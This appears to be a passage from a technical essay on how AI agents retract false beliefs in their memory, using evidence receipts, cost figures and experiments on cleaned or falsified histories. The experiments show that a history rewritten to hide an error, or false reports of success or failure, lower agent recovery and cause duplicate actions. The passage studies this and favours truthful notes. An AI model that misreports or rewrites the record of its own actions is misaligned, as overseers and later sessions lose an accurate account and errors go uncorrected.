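When the receipt listing the evidence for a whole summary was wrong, the error always kept material that should have been withdrawn. The model had listed the evidence for individual sentences, but the program treated each set of evidence as enough to support the entire summary. Suppose the planner writes "order 17 can arrive by 13:00, and the customer's loading bay will be free". The program would keep both claims because of evidence about truck 2, even after the customer had given the bay to someone else. Recording the evidence for each claim in a separate receipt prevents this.

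The retracted papers affected only seven summaries, so the 33 per cent is very uncertain. A better estimate comes from ten further deletions of randomly chosen papers, in which 41 per cent of summary receipts and 18 per cent of merge receipts wrongly kept an item.

Asking the model again shows whether it would still reach the conclusion, but not whether the remaining sources support it, because the model may fill the gap from its general knowledge. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, gave the same verdict on more than 90 per cent of the items, but it could make the same mistake. Nobody has yet checked the items by hand.

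Rebuilding the whole network without the retracted papers is even less informative. Choudhary built it twice from the same 300 abstracts, and the two versions differed in 29,475 items. A version built without the retracted papers differed from the first in only 6,248. Because the random variation was nearly five times as large as the difference after deletion, comparing versions could not show which changes the deletion caused. Delete and rederive would have the same problem if a language model did the rederiving.

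### When the world still holds the error

Withdrawing a belief doesn't undo what the planner did because of it. On the afternoon of the leak, the planner told the customer that order 17 would be late, and it may have lent the forklift to another driver. If someone deletes the false belief and all record of these actions, the planner will have no reason to send a correction in its next session.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of tidying in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents partway through a planning task, at 319 points where the agent had entered a wrong value. They changed the written history but left the wrong value in place, and asked either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 to continue. They measured *recovery*, the share of the next few unfinished entries, usually three, that were correct at the end.

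| History given to the model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% |
| Unchanged, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Unchanged, plus a note giving the error and the correct value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The last two histories contain the same correct value, but only the one with the truthful note helped. The rewritten history was worse than leaving the mistake alone.

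In a second experiment, on simulated everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues varied both whether a database change had really happened and what the history reported. If the change had not happened, a false report of success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45 to 28 per cent. If it had happened, a true report of success raised the share from 38 to 49 per cent. Among tasks where the change had added a row, a false report of failure led Claude Sonnet 5 to add it again in 51 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent when the report was true. A planner that wrongly records a correction as unsent may similarly write to the customer twice.

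The truthful note and the rewritten history differ in more than whether they are true. The note came from the user and implied that work remained, while the rewritten entry appeared as the agent's own completed action. The note also helped mostly at the entry it named. In a separate test, a note that flagged the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect.

After finding the leak, the planner should therefore leave the old message in its history and add a note such as "This message came from a what-if run. The expected arrival is 12:55. Nobody has sent a correction." After sending a correction, it should check that the message went out before recording the repair as done. It also has to check whether the other driver has already taken the forklift, because correcting the record won't bring the forklift back.

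### Paying at the time of writing or later

In Choudhary's test, writing the receipts cost roughly $0.30 at list prices and accounted for about a quarter of the text the model produced while building the network. Compared with a plain list of sources, they made the stored network about 10 per cent larger. Working out what to delete then took between 1 and 21 milliseconds and no calls to a model.

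Checking the merges and summaries afterwards took five model calls each, or 410 calls for the 82 that the two deletions affected. The receipts identified those 82. Without the receipts, Choudhary would have needed 1,120 calls per deletion to recheck all 224 merges and summaries.

Interpreting a whole conversation takes more computation, mostly to extract the links between claims from ordinary language. The program by He and colleagues used about 495,000 tokens to process a stream of 32,000, though after about 15 questions it saved tokens compared with rereading the full text each time. Finding the dependants of a retracted claim took less than a microsecond, and replaying the recorded steps took at most 190 microseconds, which is also too short for a dispatcher to notice.

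An agent can also wait and check its notes when it needs them. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TRACE* with an agent that returns to a team after others have changed the shared plans. In 60 episodes where no message explicitly invalidated an old note, checking on return gave 59 per cent accuracy and used about 500,000 tokens per episode. A system that revised its memory whenever new information arrived reached 81 per cent but used about two million. That system kept an up-to-date account of the situation rather than a full set of labels, so the comparison is more about when to update memory than what to record.

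The planner can't predict which assumption will fail, but it can take more care with conclusions that lead to messages or bookings. For the rest, it could just log which notes each session read. If three of twelve later sessions read the note "order 17 will be late" and it was then withdrawn, the planner would recheck what those three wrote, along with the work of any session that read their notes.
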